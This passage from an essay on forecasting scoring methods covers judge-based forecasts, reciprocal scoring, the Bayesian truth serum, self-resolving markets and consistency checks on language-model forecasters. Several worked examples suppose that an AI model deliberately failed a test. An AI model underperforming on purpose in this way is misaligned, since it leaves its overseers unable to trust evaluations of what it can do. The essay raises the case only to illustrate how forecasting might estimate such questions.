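A panel can't rule on hundreds of questions, but it may not need to. *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which people predicted the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate favored industry more than continental Europe's did.

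Van Nostrand spent three minutes on an initial estimate of how accurate each claim was. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them in total. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would draw, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

The organizers scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, under which zero is perfect. The combined predictions of 19 people interested in forecasting scored about −0.5, which the organizers compare to giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is like giving a 5% chance to something that happens. Paid online workers did about as badly, but they had less time and didn't know whose judgment they were predicting.

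This is encouraging evidence that people can predict a careful researcher's verdict, but it comes from eight claims and one judge. The organizers call it an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment, and they added the online workers only afterwards. Before ruling, Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions and probabilities removed, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they were predicting. She later saw the full forecasts and changed none of her conclusions.

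The forecasts cost about 20% more than asking the judge directly, counting the value of everyone's time. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been cheaper. The method could save more if the judge checked only a small sample. She could rule on ten claims out of a hundred, and the organizers could pay forecasters ten times as much for each claim she checked. Forecasters would have the same expected reward per claim and the same incentive to be accurate.

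*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 scoring methods, confirms that rules such as the Brier score still reward honesty when there is only some chance that the answer will be checked. Forecasters could therefore predict what a named psychiatrist would conclude about each of a hundred reported cases of AI psychosis, even if the psychiatrist had time to investigate only ten.

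Forecasts that rely on a judge can be no better than the judge. Van Nostrand reread her notes a week later and reached much the same conclusions, which shows that she was consistent but not that she was right. A judge may also become unavailable. Ren and Khoja name the mathematician Daniel Litt, with no substitute, to decide whether, by the end of 2029, AI has written a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

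### Scoring forecasters against each other

For some questions, no judge will ever have enough evidence, or nobody will be around to collect a reward. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives the example of whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Forecasters' best strategy is to say no, because a prize would be worth little to them if the answer were yes.

Researchers have looked for ways to reward honest forecasts without using the outcome. The simplest is to pay people when their answers match, but this discourages them from sharing what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but expects everyone else to write "lynx", so she is more likely to be paid if she writes "lynx" too.

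Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organizer randomly divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so forecasters trying to predict another group's median have a reason to look for the truth.

Karger's team tested the idea on 1,284 people, each of whom did ten forecasting tasks. The researchers paid some a flat fee, scored some against the real outcomes, and scored the rest on how well they predicted the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Those who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those paid a flat fee. Compared with the people scored on outcomes, they spent as much time, consulted as many sources, and were slightly less accurate, though chance could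 explain the difference in accuracy.

Lehmann notes that the participants may have assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth. They might have tried less hard to predict a group no better than themselves. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

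Scoring groups by how closely their estimates agree can reward a shared mistake. Suppose two groups estimate the chance that a model failed a test on purpose, and their medians are 20% and 25%. The squared difference is only 0.0025, so both groups score very well, even if both overlooked a log that makes deliberate failure 90% likely.

If reciprocal scoring pays an expert according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median, she may have a reason to ignore a log she finds. Suppose the log leads her to believe the probability is 90%, but she expects the other group's median to be 25%. If she is right about the median, reporting 90% gives her a squared error of 0.42, while reporting 25% gives her none. She should report 90% only if she expects the other group to find the log too. Reciprocal scoring therefore needs forecasters who believe that the other group is well informed and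 honest. They must also not collude with that group.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring method in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, and further points for predicting the split accurately.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the model failed on purpose. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. The reward for each answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

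- yes: ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41
- no: ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13

"Yes" scores higher even though most experts said "no". The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think. An expert who suspects deliberate failure will tend to assume that others have noticed the same signs, so she will expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. This gives her a reason to answer "yes".

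This works in theory if there are many respondents, they choose from fixed answers, they would all have agreed before seeing their own evidence, and everyone else is honest. The third assumption is doubtful, since Lehmann reports that people in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. The 30 experts who said yes still get the bonus if they all misread the same log.

Most experiments on the truth serum haven't really tested it, because the researchers simply told people that honest answers would earn the most, and that statement alone has a strong effect. In one experiment, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while those who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honesty would earn the most, said 47%.

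Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that the statement may be false, because honesty is the best strategy only if the assumptions hold. Participants who find this out could stop trusting the researchers.

People may also learn to cheat. In a test of a related method, players of a simple repeated game soon began to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth. Players who received a flat fee were more honest. The flat fee had an advantage in this game because telling the truth required no research, but the result shows that paying people for agreement can make their answers worse. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend such methods for science, policy or business.

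### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.

Write *p* for the forecast just before hers, *q* for her own and *r* for the last one. She then receives

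*r* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose a market asks whether a model failed on purpose. The previous forecast is 40%, a forecaster raises it to 60%, and the market closes at 80%. She earns 0.24 because she moved the forecast towards its final value. If the market had closed at 20%, she would have lost 0.24. Someone who repeats the previous forecast gets nothing, so people can't profit by all giving the same answer.

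If the model didn't fail on purpose, a forecaster who raised the forecast to 60% would lose 0.41 in an ordinary market with the same scoring rule. The self-resolving market pays her 0.24 because the last forecaster made the same mistake.

She could also try to mislead the last forecaster, who sees her answer. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this becomes harder as more people with their own evidence forecast after her. If each of these people has a yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time, their formula shows that 21 of them are enough to guarantee that the forecast she expects from the last one is within one percentage point of her honest belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

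The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people come after them. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each forecast, it would receive 100 forecasts on average. This could be enough for people with good clues, but few AI questions attract 149 people who each know something different.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy rests on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and don't mind risk, and everyone knows this.
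- They would all agree if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to a different probability.
- Each person's evidence is independent of the others', given the true answer.
- Nobody's evidence is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

Only the last of these assumptions goes beyond those theorists usually make about ordinary prediction markets. The fourth is probably the least realistic for AI questions. If a hundred forecasters have all read the same system card, they share one piece of evidence, and the last forecaster may know little more than the first.

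Metaculus' *Self-resolving question methods* describes a simpler experiment on the platform, meant for disputed claims that are hard to operationalize but on which most reasonable people may later agree. Forecasts are supposed to converge as evidence appears, and the question resolves when they reach a threshold. This might work if new evidence will settle the dispute, but forecasts could also reach the threshold because many forecasters share the same mistaken belief.

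### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks can find contradictory forecasts before a question resolves, though they don't settle the question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested AI forecasters against ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but the AI researchers' median answers on human extinction broke this rule in 2023.

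The researchers measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its opposite *b*, the profit is

−2 × ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give about 0.06, because errors near certainty are more serious.

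OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions taken from forecasting platforms. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation between a model's overall inconsistency and its Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Some checks were much less useful. For example, on questions written from news articles, models that did worse on the check on opposites were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

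A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one who always says 50% passes several of the checks. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. But researchers can use the checks to compare forecasters long before their questions resolve, and the team has published 3,000 checks on questions that run to 2028.

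Platforms can build some checks into their forms. Metaculus requires the probabilities in a multiple-choice question to add up to 100%. Its older "question groups" treat each option as a separate question, so the aggregate forecasts for three rival companies could add up to 120% (50%, 40% and 30%), even though only one can win.

A question writer could also test a draft by showing one random half of a group of forecasters only the title and the other half the full criteria. If the first half says 60% and the second 35%, and the halves are large enough to rule out chance, forecasters are taking the title to mean something different from the criteria. The writer can then revise the title before the question opens.
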